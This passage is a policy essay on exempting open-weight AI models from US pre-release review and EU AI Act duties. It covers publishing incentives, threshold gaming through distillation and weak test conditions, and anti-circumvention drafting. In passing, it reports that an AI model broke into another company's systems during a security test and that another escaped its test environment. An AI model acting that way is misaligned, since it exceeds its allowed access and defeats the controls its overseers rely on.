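Companies have reason to treat the review as compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, twelve days after the limited release began.

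The exclusion of open models may have been provisional from the start. Unnamed sources cited in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) said that officials at the August briefing were already considering adding open models. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), WIRED had reported by 13 August that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

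There is no public evidence that the administration made this change. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and on 13 October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 1 September to obtain the framework's text.

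As of early December 2026, the strongest American open models are either still exempt or subject to a rule the public has not seen. According to Axios, the framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. That sentence could remain whether or not the strongest models stay exempt. It protects released models, but it would not stop the government from asking to test a model before release.

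The secrecy is hardest on open-model developers, the firms that the exclusion might help. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Any exemption should therefore let developers choose to have their models tested.

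### The incentive to publish weights

Under the reported definition, a covered model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. This definition has the same weakness as the old definition of a bank, because a developer can escape it by failing any one of the conditions. Making a model less capable would defeat the point of building it, but publishing the weights leaves its capabilities intact.

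The cost of publishing is mostly lost sales. Suppose a company called Larch expects to earn a steady profit from a new model for L months. A review would delay the launch by d months, and there is a chance p that the government would block the model altogether. If Larch publishes the weights instead, it can launch at once, but it loses a share s of its profit to firms that host the model and customers who run it themselves. Publishing is more profitable when

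1 − s > (1 − p)(1 − d/L)

For a model with a twelve-month life, a one-month delay and no chance of a block, Larch should publish only if doing so would reduce its profit by less than about 8%. A leading developer would probably lose far more. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that hosts of open models compete until prices approach the cost of computing. Avoiding a 30-day delay is therefore a poor reason to give away a valuable model.

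But the answer depends heavily on p, the chance of a block. If Larch puts p at 20%, it gains by publishing as long as doing so would cost it less than 27% of its profit. If it puts p at 60%, the threshold rises to 63%. The exemption is therefore worth most to a developer that expects its model to be blocked, and such a model is the worst one to publish because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Lawsuits and damage to Larch's reputation would weaken the incentive to publish, though Larch may expect to avoid them if it can say that the government chose not to review open models.

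Larch can also reduce s with a restrictive licence like Kimi K3's, which would let it take a share of what hosts earn. No licence condition appears in the published accounts of the US framework. If the framework has none, a firm could escape review with a restrictive licence and give up much less than Larch would under Apache 2.0.

There is no public evidence that a firm has published weights to avoid the US review. The closest case is Meta, which planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The previous version, which was closed, had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Meta also published its open model Muse Glimmer six days after the August briefing. But six days is too short to prepare a release on that scale in response, Meta had strong commercial motives,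 and Ramkumar's sources doubted that the framework would cover Meta's models anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the firms most likely to face review, have kept their leading models closed.

A developer could exploit the exemption more easily by promising to publish its model than by publishing it. A pre-release review has to classify a model while its weights are still private, so the exemption must rest on what the developer says it will do. Larch could announce an open release, skip the review, start selling access and then postpone publication indefinitely. Requiring publication by the day the first customer gets access would stop this, but it would also push a developer that skipped the review to publish a dangerous model on schedule. It is safer to require the review even when a developer promises to publish.

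### An export rule with the same gap

The United States had already written a rule that developers could avoid by publishing their models' weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control category, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public.

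The exemption followed a legal tradition, since American export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain. Oddly, though, a company might have needed permission to send a file to one customer abroad but not to post the same file for everyone in the world.

The rule didn't show how firms would respond, because two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that it can still restrict a closed model without that rule. Open models are harder to restrict. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

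### The dispute over exempting powerful models

MacCarthy argues that open models should be reviewed because publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. Companies decide whether to publish weights for business reasons, and the model behaves the same either way. He thinks it makes no sense that Muse Spark 1.2 might skip the tests Muse Spark 1.1 needed only because Meta planned to release the newer model's weights. He also notes that Kimi K3, an open model, escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

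This part of his argument is hard to answer, because an open developer can test its model before release just as a closed one can. His opponents mostly dispute what a test would achieve after release.

In the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a test of an open model soon becomes obsolete. Users retrain the model, compress it and connect it to tools, and within days there may be thousands of versions that no official has examined. Because of the original's test result, all of them would falsely appear to have been approved. Oktenli would rather test the systems people actually run, including their tools and network access.

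Oktenli is right that if users can remove a model's safeguards, a good test result is little evidence of what the model will do when a criminal uses it. But if a model can break into hospital networks before anyone has modified it, the modified versions probably can too, and a test before publication is the last chance to prevent that. Testing deployed systems also works only if operators submit to it, and attackers will not. Oktenli himself concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption that ignores capability.

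MacCarthy admits that users can strip the safeguards from some open models in minutes, but replies that people can do the same to closed models through fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). But closed developers usually run the fine-tuning on their own servers and can refuse a job or cancel an account, and distillation produces a separate model, often a less capable one. A stronger reply is that a review should measure what an open model can do without its safeguards.

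The government also needs a way to act when a model fails a review. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail, and thinks the government could enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. That would stop most businesses and many casual users, but it would do less against a foreign intelligence service that had already copied the weights. A ban works much better before the developer publishes the weights, when only one company has them.

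The main industry statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not really address whether powerful open models should stay exempt. The letter is dated 24 July, before the framework was finished, and its signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition would be the wrong response, and warn against "premature restrictions" that would hurt competition or drive development overseas. A 30-day test is a much smaller burden than a prohibition, so someone could accept nearly all of the letter and still support the test.

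The letter's strongest security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Open weights also help independent researchers find a model's weaknesses. But an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Under the US framework, "trusted partners" can get a closed model before the public does. Developers could also give security teams early access to an open model, with a few weeks to fix the vulnerabilities it finds before the weights are published. Many of the signatories profit from open models by selling chips or hosting, which explains why they dwell on the benefits but doesn't make their argument wrong.

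Opponents of review make a stronger case when they discuss its burdens. A large company can pay lawyers and wait a month, while a small developer may run out of money. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. A compulsory review might also restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing of them include First Amendment protections. These are good reasons for short deadlines, published criteria and a right to go to court, but not for exempting the most capable models from review.

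Whether a powerful open model should stay exempt depends heavily on what people can already download. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Moonshot and Alibaba were never likely to join a voluntary American review. Delaying an American model could matter a great deal if it would be the first with a certain hacking ability, but it protects almost nobody if a Chinese model with the same ability is already on the internet.

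The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead of an exemption. Leading developers would get the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security threats if they agreed to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release, so being open would not exempt it from evaluation.

Companies could game this trade in different ways. A company could meet the schedule by publishing models too old or too small to be of interest, so "capable" needs a definition. If failing an evaluation excused a company from publishing but left its antitrust protection in place, it could also benefit from failing. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the company to publish a safer model instead within a few months or lose the protection.

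### Getting under the limit

Any limit on power gives developers a reason to stop just short of it or to add power in a way that the limit does not measure. The chip maker Nvidia has done both. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

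Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing power but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

The slower connections made the chips less useful for training large models, but the government wanted to limit processing power, and Nvidia had not reduced it. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data rate. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, so that firms could not get around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation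 but had faster memory, which helps a finished model answer questions quickly. The score did not include memory speed.

AI developers can get under a limit on training computation through distillation. Suppose Larch trains a closed model with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It then has this model write a trillion tokens of text. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so this takes another 10²⁴ operations. Larch uses the text, along with other data, to train a model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, which adds 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

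The smaller model's total is 4 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the EU limit, even though it was trained on data from a model well above it. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data, but doesn't mention the computation used to train the model that generates it. Larch could publish the smaller model and claim the exemption unless the Commission designated the model first.

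This isn't necessarily gaming. Distillation is a common way to make models cheaper to run, as the industry letter points out, and the smaller model usually loses some of the larger one's abilities. Distillation becomes a problem when the smaller model keeps the dangerous abilities.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

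This would cover many models that a pure computation limit misses, but the price threshold would cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and V3 took slightly more computation than Larch's smaller model. A modest fall in prices would put both under $5 million. The bill also referred only to distillation from a model in the first group, so if a developer distilled a large model into a medium one and then distilled that into a small one, the small one would not be covered. A developer also may not know where its data came from, since the public web now contains a lot of text written by other companies' models.

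A capability limit avoids these problems but depends on how someone runs the tests. Suppose a law withdraws the exemption from any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. Larch's model has a 10% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. If Larch allows one attempt, the model completes about 10% of the tasks. If it allows ten independent attempts, the model completes

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

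Larch could truthfully report the lower figure and stay exempt, even though an attacker can keep trying until the money runs out. Larch could also test the model without tools that attackers would use, or with safeguards that make it refuse. The law should therefore specify the number of attempts and the tools, and require tests on a version without safeguards. If the developer has run several tests of the same ability, the highest result should count.

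### Choosing what triggers the limit

The main advantage of using training computation as a test is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody knows it until the model exists. A law can combine the two tests, but a developer can escape regulation more easily if a model must meet both to be covered than if meeting either is enough.

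| What ends the exemption | Main strength | Cheapest way to stay exempt |
|---|---|---|
| High training computation | Developers can predict it | Distil a larger model |
| High measured capability | Follows the danger more closely | Choose weak test conditions |
| Both | Spares large but harmless models | Get under either limit |
| Either | Catches small but dangerous models | Get under both limits |

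A legislature that mainly fears dangerous models should end the exemption for any model that exceeds either a compute limit or a capability limit. The EU comes close to this, because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But designation takes longer than publishing a model, which a developer can do in an afternoon, so a capability limit for open models only works if someone tests them before publication.

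Classified tests stop developers from training a model to do badly on known questions, but they also leave honest developers unsure whether the law covers them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler screen based on computation or capability. A developer could then find out whether it needs a review.

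The screen should not burden volunteers who fine-tune small models. The law could require it only for models that took more than, say, 10²⁴ operations to train, and for smaller models distilled from one above the main limit. Very efficient small models would still go unscreened, but the legislature could reduce their number by lowering the 10²⁴ figure as training methods improve.

A legislature could also require review only for models with dangerous abilities beyond those of any model people can already download. This would spare American developers a pointless delay when a Chinese equivalent exists. But every open release would raise the threshold for reviewing the next one, so a series of models, each barely more dangerous than the last, could pass without any review. To prevent this, officials would need to compare new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest release.

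A limit on the exemption might read:

> Before publishing a model's weights, a developer must submit the model for safety testing if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or exceeds the limit on the published capability screen. Any model distilled from one above either limit must be screened, whatever its size. The regulator must respond within 30 days; otherwise, the developer may publish.

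The rest of the exemption could stay, so an open developer above the limit would still be excused from any paperwork its release made redundant. Larch would gain nothing by promising to publish, since the test would come first. The deadline would cap the delay for honest developers at a month, but it might also let a dangerous model through if the regulator is understaffed, so a legislature that adopts this limit has to pay for enough people to run the tests.

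## Adding anti-circumvention clauses and enforcing the exemption

Even when a legislature words an exemption carefully, a firm may find a way to meet every condition while giving the public almost nothing. The legislature can amend the law after this happens, or it can include an anti-circumvention clause from the start, which denies the exemption to arrangements made to get around its conditions. Under such a clause, officials and judges decide what the conditions were meant to achieve, and they do so after a firm has acted. American courts have faced this question in customs law for well over a century, because importers design goods to qualify for a lower duty.

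### Dark sugar and temporary seats

In the 1870s the United States taxed imported sugar by its colour. Officials compared each shipment with numbered bottles of sugar from Holland, which ranged from dark to nearly white. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound on the darkest grades and higher on paler ones, plus a surcharge of 25%. Pale sugar had usually been purer, but new manufacturing methods could produce sugar that was both dark and pure. When S. & W. Welsh imported some in 1879, the collector of the port of New York relied on a chemical test to charge the duty for a higher grade. He argued that the makers had darkened the sugar to reduce the tax.

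The importers won in the Supreme Court in *Merritt v. Welsh* (October term 1881). The court accepted that Congress might have chosen colour in the mistaken belief that it always indicated quality. But the law clearly specified colour, so the collector could not substitute a chemical test. "Has not a manufacturer a right to make his goods as he pleases?" the court asked. If the colour test had stopped working, Congress could replace it. The court did assume that nobody had coloured the sugar after it was made. The trial judge had been willing to hear evidence of such colouring, but the collector had none.

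Ford's case, 130 years later, was about a feature that it removed after import. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles, which is a difference of $4,500 on a van worth $20,000. From 2009 Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Before the vans left the port, a contractor took out the seats, bolted a steel panel over the footwells and sent the vans on to customers as two-seat cargo vans. (Yew and colleagues attribute this scheme to Chrysler, the maker of the PT Cruiser, but the court record is about Ford.)

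Ford relied on an old rule that customs officers must classify goods in the condition in which they arrive. The Court of International Trade agreed with Ford in 2017, but the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". The appeals court reasoned that a vehicle's design includes its maker's intended use, so the court could consider Ford's plans for the van as well as its condition on arrival.

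Some of the evidence favoured Ford. The vans shared a chassis with the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and had windows in the sliding side doors. But the rear seats had no headrests, lacked some of the wires that support a passenger's back, and were covered in cheaper fabric than the front seats. Customs officials found that removing the rear seats took less than a minute. Ford had signed a contract to have every rear seat removed and discarded before customers ordered the vans. Its brochures advertised the vans for cargo. The court concluded that Ford had designed the vans to carry goods.

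The government also argued that the seats were a "disguise or artifice", which, if accepted, would have defeated Ford whatever the tariff said about design. The court did not decide that point, although it called the seats a sham in passing. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) wrongly reports that the court found an artifice. The ruling depends on the words "principally designed", and it leaves importers free to design goods for a lower duty, as the customs law blog post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) emphasises. If the tariff had referred to vehicles with two rows of seats, Ford would have had a much better case.

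The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in 2020. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million, which also settled claims that it had understated the value of some vans. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* notes that the claims were allegations only, with no determination of liability.

A drafter can therefore use the wording of each condition to decide how much a court may consider purpose. Requiring a developer to "publish the weights" resembles the sugar tariff, while requiring it to release a model "designed for the public to use and modify" resembles the van tariff and would let a court consider the developer's plans and brochures. A purposive word affects only the condition it appears in, so some laws add a general anti-circumvention clause.

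### One split model, three tests

Suppose a company called Maple builds a model in two parts. The base holds 95% of the weights, and a small module holds the rest. Maple trains them together, so the base works badly alone. On a standard test of 100 questions, the complete model answers 80 correctly and the base answers 35. Maple publishes the base under Apache 2.0 and describes it accurately. It keeps the module private, calls it an optional plug-in and sells access to the complete model. Since the European Commission's guidelines let developers sell plug-ins alongside an open model, Maple claims that its paid product is an exempt model with an extra, and it writes no documentation for either part.

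American tax law has a general test for arrangements that comply on paper. Under the economic-substance rule, which Congress added to the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meet two conditions. It must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" for it besides that tax. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) reproduces the rule's text.

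The rule can defeat a scheme that breaks no other provision. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform and devised a four-step plan, codenamed Project Soy, to exploit it. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, which let the company claim a $2.4 billion deduction when an affiliate sold its stake in a Belgian business to Liberty Global's British parent. On appeal, the government did not dispute that the plan mechanically complied with the tax code. But the company had admitted that the first three steps had no meaningful economic effect and no substantial purpose apart from tax. The court refused the deduction in April 2026, with one judge dissenting.

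Maple would probably fail the first part of this test. Splitting the model has changed very little apart from gaining Maple the exemption, because Maple still sells the same service and has given away only a part that nobody would pay for. The second part is harder to apply because Maple can say that a separate module is easier to update, and officials might need its internal emails to prove otherwise.

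The purpose test also has a more serious flaw when a legislature wants firms to respond to the exemption. A developer might publish a complete, useful model only because the exemption made this worthwhile. With no other purpose, it would fail the test even though it did what the legislature hoped. Tax law has a way around this problem. The Tenth Circuit applied the rule because Liberty Global sought a benefit that Congress had not intended. A drafter who borrows the rule should apply it to the device a firm adds, such as Maple's split, and not to the decision to publish.

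The European Union's Digital Markets Act has an anti-circumvention clause, Article 13. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that the Commission identifies partly by their size. Article 13 forbids a company to split up its services by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get round the size thresholds. A designated gatekeeper must not behave in any way that "undermines effective compliance" with its main duties, and must not make its service worse for people who use their rights under the Act.

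The ban on splitting closely fits what Maple did, since Maple divided a model by technical means. But it covers only splitting done "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, so officials would again have to prove Maple's motive. The ban on undermining compliance depends on effects, which are easier to prove than motive. An official could run the same test on the published base and on the service Maple sells, and compare the scores, 35 and 80. The drafter would have to adapt the wording of this second ban, because an exempt developer has few duties left to undermine. A suitable version would forbid conduct that undermines the public's ability to use and modify the released model.

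The AI Act has no comparable article protecting its open-source exemption, but EU courts apply a general principle that a firm may not abuse EU law by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining an advantage. It is uncertain how they would apply this principle to a model like Maple's.

In his essay on perverse innovation, Burk suggests borrowing from patent law. Under its doctrine of equivalents, a competitor who replaces part of a patented invention with a known substitute still infringes the patent. Burk would apply a similar standard to regulation, so that a firm could not escape a rule by making a trivial or familiar change.

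This is the simplest way to deal with Maple. The law requires developers to publish a model's weights, and Maple's module is a file of numbers learned in training that the complete model needs to work properly, whether or not it is called a plug-in. An engineer could establish this by inspecting the product, without asking why Maple built it that way.

But Burk wants to reward real invention, so his standard would let a new kind of workaround succeed. If Maple devised an ingenious new way to split models, it could keep the exemption, though the base would still be useless to the public. For open models, the drafter should adopt only half of his proposal and ask whether the withheld part does the job of something the developer must publish, however original the method.

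A clause that combines the useful parts of these tests might read:

> A developer loses the exemption if it splits, weakens or relabels a model in a way that leaves the public with substantially less than the exemption's conditions are meant to secure. The regulator need not prove the developer's motive. Publishing a model to qualify for the exemption is not circumvention, and neither is removing a dangerous ability if the developer says it has done so.

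A company that publishes a small model and sells a larger one would keep the exemption, because it has not split or weakened anything. Maple would lose the exemption. A developer that removes knowledge of dangerous chemistry before release would keep the exemption, but could not cite safety to justify removing the model's ability to write French.

### Precise rules or a broad standard

The phrase "substantially less" is open to dispute. The drafter could instead write a precise rule that any weights trained together with a published model are part of that model. Developers could then tell immediately whether the rule applied to them. The rule would cover Maple, but another firm could avoid it by training its base first, weakening it, and training the module afterwards, so officials would need a second rule and probably a third.

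The Supreme Court defended precise rules in the sugar case, writing that "uncertainty and ambiguity are the bane of commerce". It preferred losing some revenue for a while to letting officials guess what Congress had meant, because Congress could change the test at any moment. The Court was optimistic about Congress, which knew about the pipe-tobacco gap for years and had still not closed it sixteen years after creating it. With AI, a delay may also do permanent harm if a gap in the rules lets a developer publish a dangerous model without testing it.

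Some judges and business groups still worry about uncertainty. The full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear Liberty Global's case in August 2026, over the objection of three judges. In their dissent in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), they argued that a test based on what Congress intended gives courts and the government too much latitude and taxpayers too little clarity. They preferred a recent Tax Court ruling that judges must first decide separately whether the economic-substance rule is relevant, by looking at how earlier courts have used it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a manufacturers' group told the appeals court that the Ford ruling had created uncertainty about duties.

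Those objections came from large companies and their trade groups, which can at least pay for advice. A small developer has more reason to fear a vague clause. In the earlier example, a fine deterred Aster much more easily than Birch, because Aster only had to loosen its licence, while Birch planned to publish an almost unusable model. Suppose a broad standard gives each of them a 5% chance of losing its claim, with or without a fine.

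| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the exemption | €50,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Cost of qualifying | €20,000 | €400,000 |
| Expected gain if the claim is certain to succeed | €30,000 | €1,600,000 |
| Expected gain with a 5% risk and a €1 million fine | −€22,500 | €1,450,000 |
| Expected gain with a 5% risk and no fine | €27,500 | €1,500,000 |

Removing the fine brings Aster back and makes little difference to Birch. The regulator should therefore use a broad standard to determine which firms must start performing the ordinary duties, but fine only firms that concealed something or carried on after it told them to stop. Officials would still have to find cases like Birch's, but Birch would at least have to undergo the testing and audits it had hoped to avoid.

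The drafter can also exclude most small developers from the broad standard by applying it only when a developer or one of its connected companies sells something based on the model or uses it in a business. If none of them earns anything from the model, they have little reason to follow Maple in crippling the public version. Volunteers would then need to check only the precise conditions. A company like Maple would also face the broad standard, but it could better afford a lawyer to interpret it.

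### Who has to show what

Under the AI Act, a developer decides for itself whether its model qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines set out the conditions and the Commission's powers, but mention no duty to declare use of the exemption. Officials may therefore learn that a developer is relying on it only when they ask for technical documentation and find that none exists.

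Under customs law, by contrast, Ford had to state on its import papers that its vans were passenger vehicles, which gave officials a specific claim to check. The Port of Baltimore told Ford in February 2012 that it was investigating, and the customs service ruled against the company eleven months later.

An exemption for open models should require developers to publish a similar declaration on the day of release. It could fit on one page, naming the version, its licence and the place to download it. It should also list any weights or software that the developer has withheld, and any products it sells that use the model. Maple would have to either disclose its module, which would invite questions, or make a false statement by leaving it out. It is much easier to prove that a statement is false than that a lawful arrangement defeats the law's purpose. A volunteer might take an hour to complete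 the form. Anyone who forgets to file it should have 30 days to do so after a reminder, so that honest projects don't lose their exemption through an oversight.

The developer should have to prove that it meets the exemption's ordinary conditions, because it knows what it trained and what it published. Proving that a release is not a circumvention is harder, especially for a small firm that doesn't know what the circumvention methods are. The regulator should therefore first have to show that the public version is substantially less useful because of something the developer did, and the developer would then have to explain why it did so.

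A firm that is unsure whether the exemption covers a planned release could ask for an advance ruling, which binds the regulator if the firm has described the facts truthfully. Importers can already get such rulings on how customs officers will classify their goods. Under its settlement, Ford must request one for certain vehicles it starts importing over the next five years. John Peterson, a customs lawyer quoted by Trade Law Daily, called this requirement a first. He also said the government increasingly holds it against importers if they didn't ask for a ruling, even though asking is optional.

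An AI regulator should not copy that last practice, because students who didn't know they could ask for a ruling would look guilty. The regulator should make rulings quick and free for small developers. If it doesn't answer within, say, 60 days, the developer could treat its model as exempt until told otherwise. That default would be too risky for safety tests on powerful models, but it would be acceptable for paperwork, which officials can demand later without much harm.

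Large firms might use advance rulings to find out where the exemption's boundary lies. Maple could submit ten ways of dividing its model and adopt whichever one the regulator accepted. The regulator can discourage this by ruling only on releases that a firm has already built and by requiring the firm to disclose its earlier requests. The regulator should also publish each ruling without confidential details. This would show other firms what had worked, but it would give small developers the same information that a large company buys from its lawyers.

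Disputes also need to end sooner than Ford's, which lasted twelve years from the notice of investigation to the settlement. Few models stay commercially important for anything like that long. During a dispute, the regulator should be able to demand the documentation that a developer without the exemption would owe, and keep it confidential. If the developer wins, its only loss will be the cost of preparing the documents, which the regulator could refund.

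### Complaints from people who download the model

Officials cannot try out every release, but people who download one will soon notice if it doesn't work. Under the AI Act, "downstream providers", firms that build AI systems on someone else's model, may lodge a complaint against that model's provider. Complaints must include reasons and certain information.

This right may not cover the best witnesses against Maple. A start-up that downloads the base, finds it useless and chooses another model has built nothing on it, so it may not count as a downstream provider. Firms that pay for the complete model do count, but the product they receive works. Researchers and competitors don't have this right, though they can write to the authorities.

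The Digital Markets Act lets more people report a problem. Any third party, including competitors and ordinary users, can inform the authorities about a gatekeeper's conduct, but the authorities have full discretion over what to do and need not follow up. This approach would suit an exemption for open models, since competitors may complain just to cause trouble. Anyone could report a suspicious release, but officials would have to answer only complaints that included a test someone else could repeat, such as Maple's two scores.

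### Taking back the advantage

If a firm only has to hand over what it saved when someone catches it, breaking the rules costs it nothing extra. The earlier formula for a doubtful claim shows how large the penalty has to be. Leaving aside the cost of qualifying, a false claim that saves V, with a chance q of being caught and a fine F, is worthwhile if

(1 − q)V > qF

If a firm that wrongly claims the exemption only loses the saving when caught, the claim is worthwhile unless the firm is certain to be caught. If officials catch one such firm in five, deterring it takes an additional penalty of at least four times the saving. That is €200,000 for an exemption worth €50,000, and €8 million for one worth €2 million.

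Ford's $365 million settlement consisted of about $183.5 million in lost duties and a little over $181 million in penalties, according to Trade Law Daily. Peterson thought the amount typical of a case of simple negligence and called the settlement "rather gentlemanly". When the penalty is about equal to the saving, a firm can still expect to profit from a scheme if it thinks its chance of being caught is below about half. This calculation excludes legal costs and bad publicity, which Ford faced for twelve years.

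Repayment is harder for an AI exemption because most of what the developer saved is work it didn't do. The obvious remedy is to make the developer do the work late and charge it what it saved by the delay. But a developer that has lost its training records can't write accurate documentation, so the penalty for destroying records should be higher than the penalty for wrongly claiming the exemption. If the exemption also excused the developer from safety tests, late tests may find a danger that can no longer be removed.

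Honest disclosure should reduce the penalty. In American tax law, the penalty for a transaction that lacks economic substance is 20% of the underpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts and 40% if not. For an open model, the declaration on release day could serve as the disclosure. If the regulator later rejected the exemption claim, a developer that had fully described its arrangement would only have to do the compliance work it had skipped.

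### What the EU's AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so companies with a turnover below €500 million face the €15 million maximum. A developer with a turnover of €1 million could in theory be fined fifteen times that, although EU law requires fines to be proportionate.

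These powers would be enough to deal with Maple. The Office could ask Maple which weights its paid service uses, and test that service against the published base. If the Office concluded that the module was part of the model, Maple would have to provide technical documentation for the whole model, including the module. Fining Maple would be harder to justify, because the guidelines expressly let developers sell plug-ins and premium versions. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model would achieve little in most open-source cases, because other people would already have copies of the weights.

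The Office is likely to enforce gently at first. In its guidelines, it promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages developers to talk to it informally while training a model. A developer can use those talks to ask whether its release will qualify, but the guidelines don't provide for an answer that would bind the Office later.

The guidelines also favour firms that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to comply with the Act. The Office will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. It expects other providers to report how they comply, and says they may receive more requests for information. For an open developer that hasn't signed, sending this report is the nearest thing to declaring itself exempt. A large company will probably send one, but a volunteer group may not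 know that the Office expects it.

The Commission wrote its guidelines a year before it could impose fines, so they contain no decided case on open-source status. Outsiders may find it hard to see later inquiries, because the Office prefers to begin informally and must protect the business secrets it obtains. A lack of published decisions would therefore be poor evidence that developers are claiming the exemption correctly. The Office could fix this by publishing a short, anonymous summary whenever it accepts or rejects a claim, even if it settles it by phone.

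## Testing a draft exemption before it becomes law

A drafter can find many gaps before any firm does by playing a firm that wants the exemption and wants to give away as little as possible. Software engineers call this red teaming. For an exemption, it takes five steps:

1. Write down what the public should get in return for the waived duties, in enough detail to settle an awkward case.
2. List the conditions, including definitions, dates and the words that determine who or what is exempt.
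3. Find the cheapest change that satisfies each condition, then the cheapest release that satisfies all of them.
4. Work out what the public would get from that release.
5. If the public would get too little, redraft and return to the second step, this time testing some honest releases too.

The people playing the firm should not be the ones who wrote the draft exemption. They need a licensing lawyer, an engineer and an estimate of how much the firm would save by avoiding the waived duties, because no firm will use a workaround that costs more than it saves.

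### Earlier tests of bills

In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) tested SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against disasters. Chilson, who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission, took the role of the officials who would enforce the bill rather than the firms it would regulate.

In one scenario, a security company checks its code with a tool built on a large AI model. The tool misses a fault, and computers across California crash, causing $400 million in damage. The bill's threshold for this kind of harm was $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity", so an ambitious prosecutor could still go after the model's developer and could use the disaster itself as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. In the other scenario, an official who wants to stop AI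 development issues guidance that developers who publish a model's weights are not taking reasonable care.

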